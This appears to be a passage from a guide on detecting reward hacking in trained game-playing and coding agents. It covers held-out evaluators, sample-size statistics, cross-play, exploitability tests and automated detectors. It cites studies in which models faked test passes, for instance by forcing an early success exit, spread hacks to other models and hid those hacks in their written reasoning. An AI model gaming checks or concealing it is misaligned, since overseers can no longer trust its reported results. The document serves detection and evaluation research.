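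A measure kept out of training can reveal whether a reward is being gamed. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for writing programs that passed a standard testing tool. The models could fake a pass, for instance by making the tool exit early with a success code. The researchers also ran the same inputs in isolation with a stricter evaluator that was not used in training. When the instructions described these tricks, the rewarded pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero.

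The strict evaluator could also fail legitimate programs for unrelated reasons. Hu and colleagues therefore confirmed a hack only if the program passed the standard test, failed the strict one and contained a known trick. Similarly, a game designer could require both a gap between reward and wins and a specific behaviour that explains it, such as circling.

Keeping a measure out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training a model against a language model that monitored its output sometimes made a separate deception detector less accurate, and vice versa. A win rate is safer because the rules of the game determine who wins. A measure of honesty or playing style needs occasional checking against human judgement.

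The timing of reward hacking is hard to judge from early results. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding tasks and recorded when hacks reached at least half of a model's answers. A model that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach this point, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The paper's simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, predicted the typical timing under new settings with an error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs under those settings. The simulator needs the new run to draw on the same pool of tasks, which would be hard to ensure when opponents keep changing the task as they learn.

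### Training on the intermediate reward alone

The designer can find out which behaviour an intermediate reward favours by training one agent without the terminal reward. In the earlier hill example, this agent would hold the hill until time ran out. In Google Research Football, an agent trained only on the checkpoint rewards would have no reason to shoot once it had collected all ten.

This result is a worst case, because the terminal reward may be large enough to prevent the behaviour. If the main agent's intermediate reward climbs towards that of the agent trained on that reward alone, the designer should look closely at how the main agent plays. The check can miss an exploit that the agent fails to find, or one that needs a cooperative opponent, so the designer should run the check once against fixed opponents and once in self-play.

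### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose two policies have true win rates p₁ and p₂. The number of games each policy must play for a test to detect the difference is about

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the policies are equal, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

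| Win rates to tell apart | Games needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

With 100 games per policy, a test would detect a drop in win rate from 55 to 50 per cent only about one time in nine. Finding no significant difference after 100 games is therefore almost no evidence that a bonus is harmless.

Having both policies play from the same starting positions against the same opponents can reduce the number of games needed. If their results correlate at 0.5, half as many games are enough. Playing the two policies against each other takes about 780 games in total to distinguish a 55 per cent win rate from an even match, but it doesn't show how either would do against other opponents.

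Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong and the tests are independent, a designer who tests 20 checkpoints at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

These figures apply to two particular trained policies. Comparing two reward functions also requires several training runs with each, because runs with the same reward can end with different win rates. If the true win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between the averages of five runs per reward has a margin of error of about 7 points, even if every policy plays a million games.

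### Unfamiliar partners and opponents trained to win

Cross-play tests an agent with partners or opponents it didn't train with. The designer can train several teams from different random starts and then swap players between them. If the original teams win 90 per cent of their games and the mixed teams 55 per cent, the players probably depend on private conventions, like the blank lines in Among Us. Checking for such conventions requires new partners as well as new opponents, and the main Werewolf and Among Us tests had no new partners.

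A lower score in cross-play doesn't prove reward hacking, because two good football teams may use different passing signals. Cross-play can also fail to reveal a reward hack if every team learned the same one.

Partners can pick up a hack during a cross-play test. Hu and colleagues gave clean coding models passing programs that a reward-hacking model had written for other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 51.5 per cent of its programs after seeing three examples from one such source, and in 84.9 per cent after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 and most of the smaller models stayed below 1 per cent, so the result depended heavily on the choice of partner. On hard tasks, some hacks continued to spread between clean models after the reward-hacking model was no longer present. A cross-play test should therefore start each game with fresh copies of the partners and no shared memory, and a separate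 test should check whether hacks spread between partners.

A harder test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it, using only the terminal reward. This measures exploitability, which is how much more a best response earns against the agent than against perfect play. In a symmetric game without draws, no opponent can win more than 50 per cent of its games on average against perfect play. If the new opponent wins 80 per cent of its games against the agent, the agent is exploitable by at least 30 percentage points.

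This opponent should find weaknesses such as farming. In the earlier table, the agent that put off winning lost 87 per cent of its games to an opponent with a 4 per cent chance of winning during each loop. But an agent can also be exploitable because it hasn't trained for long enough. The football agent comfortably beat its own training opponent but lost by about twelve goals to a purpose-trained one. To find out whether the intermediate reward is responsible, the designer should run the same test on an agent trained without it.

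Measuring exploitability takes a lot of compute because each test requires training a new opponent. That opponent is rarely a best response, so its win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If it fails to beat the agent, the agent may be strong or the opponent may have learned badly.

The designer can also freeze the opponents and continue training the agent on the terminal reward alone. If its win rate rises quickly, the intermediate reward was probably holding the agent back. If it doesn't, the agent may still be stuck in a habit because it no longer explores alternatives.

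### Removing rewards and altering messages

Removing one reward term at a time and retraining each time helps show which term causes a problem. Everything else has to stay the same, but the Among Us researchers also changed other things when they added the speaking reward. The test also misses terms that can replace each other. If agents can farm either posts or gold, removing one reward may not change the win rate because they switch to the other.

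Results from one game may not apply to another. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that of 30 design choices for automated reward writing tested on nine tasks, only four clearly helped.

For rewards based on influence, the designer also needs to know why listeners changed their minds. The game can be replayed from the moment before a message, with one of these changes:

- a blank message, to see whether the listeners would have changed anyway;
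- a paraphrase, to see whether they respond to the wording;
- a message of similar length from another game, to see whether they respond to any message at all;
- the same accusation against a different player, to see whether they use the content.

If an accusation sways votes equally whoever it names, and even when it contradicts what the listeners saw, the listeners are following the speaker instead of weighing the evidence. The speaker may then be earning influence reward without helping them find the imposter. However, altered messages may be unlike any in training, so the listeners could be reacting partly to the unfamiliarity.

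### Automated detectors

Evaluator stress tests, developed in 2025, apply the same idea to the scoring system. The tester changes something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting or a quirk of the simulated physics, and checks that the substance is still the same. If the score changes a lot, it probably depended on a weakness in the evaluator.

This approach caught 81.7 per cent of the reward hacking in 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes that experts had labelled, and 78.4 per cent of its alarms were correct. On 1,200 language model outputs, it caught 78.6 per cent of the reward hacking, and 74.2 per cent of its alarms were correct. The tests need new alterations for each kind of task.

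The share of correct alarms depends on how common reward hacking is. It occurred in 21.3 per cent of the labelled episodes, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the clean ones. If only 2 per cent of episodes contained hacking, 1,000 episodes would produce about 16 correct alarms and 60 false ones. The detector would still be useful for choosing which episodes to watch, but not for penalising agents automatically.

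Language models can also look for reward hacking in written records. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 5,021 responses from several public collections, and the best were about 93 per cent accurate. But on records of long, multi-turn work with tools, four of the strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The collections also differed in their tasks and labels, so the number of turns may not be the cause. Still, a full game of Among Us is more like the long records than the short ones.

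Comparing several records at once may help detect gaming. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) treats detection as finding the outlier in a group, and Quan and colleagues cite its finding that this works better than judging each record alone. In games, a designer could give the detector several matches from the same starting position, some won and some lost.

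Another method, *hacktrace* (2026), uses small classifiers to score a coding model for shortcuts while it is still writing. The score can also serve as a penalty in training, but the designer then needs another detector for the final check, because the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding shortcuts.

An agent's own explanations are weak evidence of whether it is gaming a reward. When Hu and colleagues gave models no instructions about the tricks, two of the four models hid or disguised nearly all their confirmed hacks in their written reasoning. Review by another agent let fewer hacks through, but reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

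### When the win rate is the wrong measure

All these checks treat winning as the true objective, but some ways of winning are unwelcome. A football agent might learn to exploit a simulator flaw that lets the ball pass through the goalkeeper at a certain angle. Its win rate would rise in training, in cross-play and against purpose-trained opponents. The designer could find the flaw by watching unusual wins, or by slightly changing the ball's size or speed and replaying the matches. A small change should affect ordinary skill less than a trick that depends on an exact collision.

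*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a more serious case, in which a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's main reward measured task success, and the robot scored poorly on a separate measure of human preferences.

In hidden-role games, agents can help their team win by inventing evidence. If the designer also wants honest agents, a program can compare each factual claim with the game's record and report the share that are false. It should also check what the speaker had seen, because an agent may make a false claim by mistake or a true one by guessing.

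Other standards are harder to measure. When two researchers rated videos of the simulated robots, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot had completed the task but only 0.54 for whether it had moved naturally. A designer who cares about how agents win should therefore write down what counts as acceptable before looking at the results, and have more than one person judge the same games.
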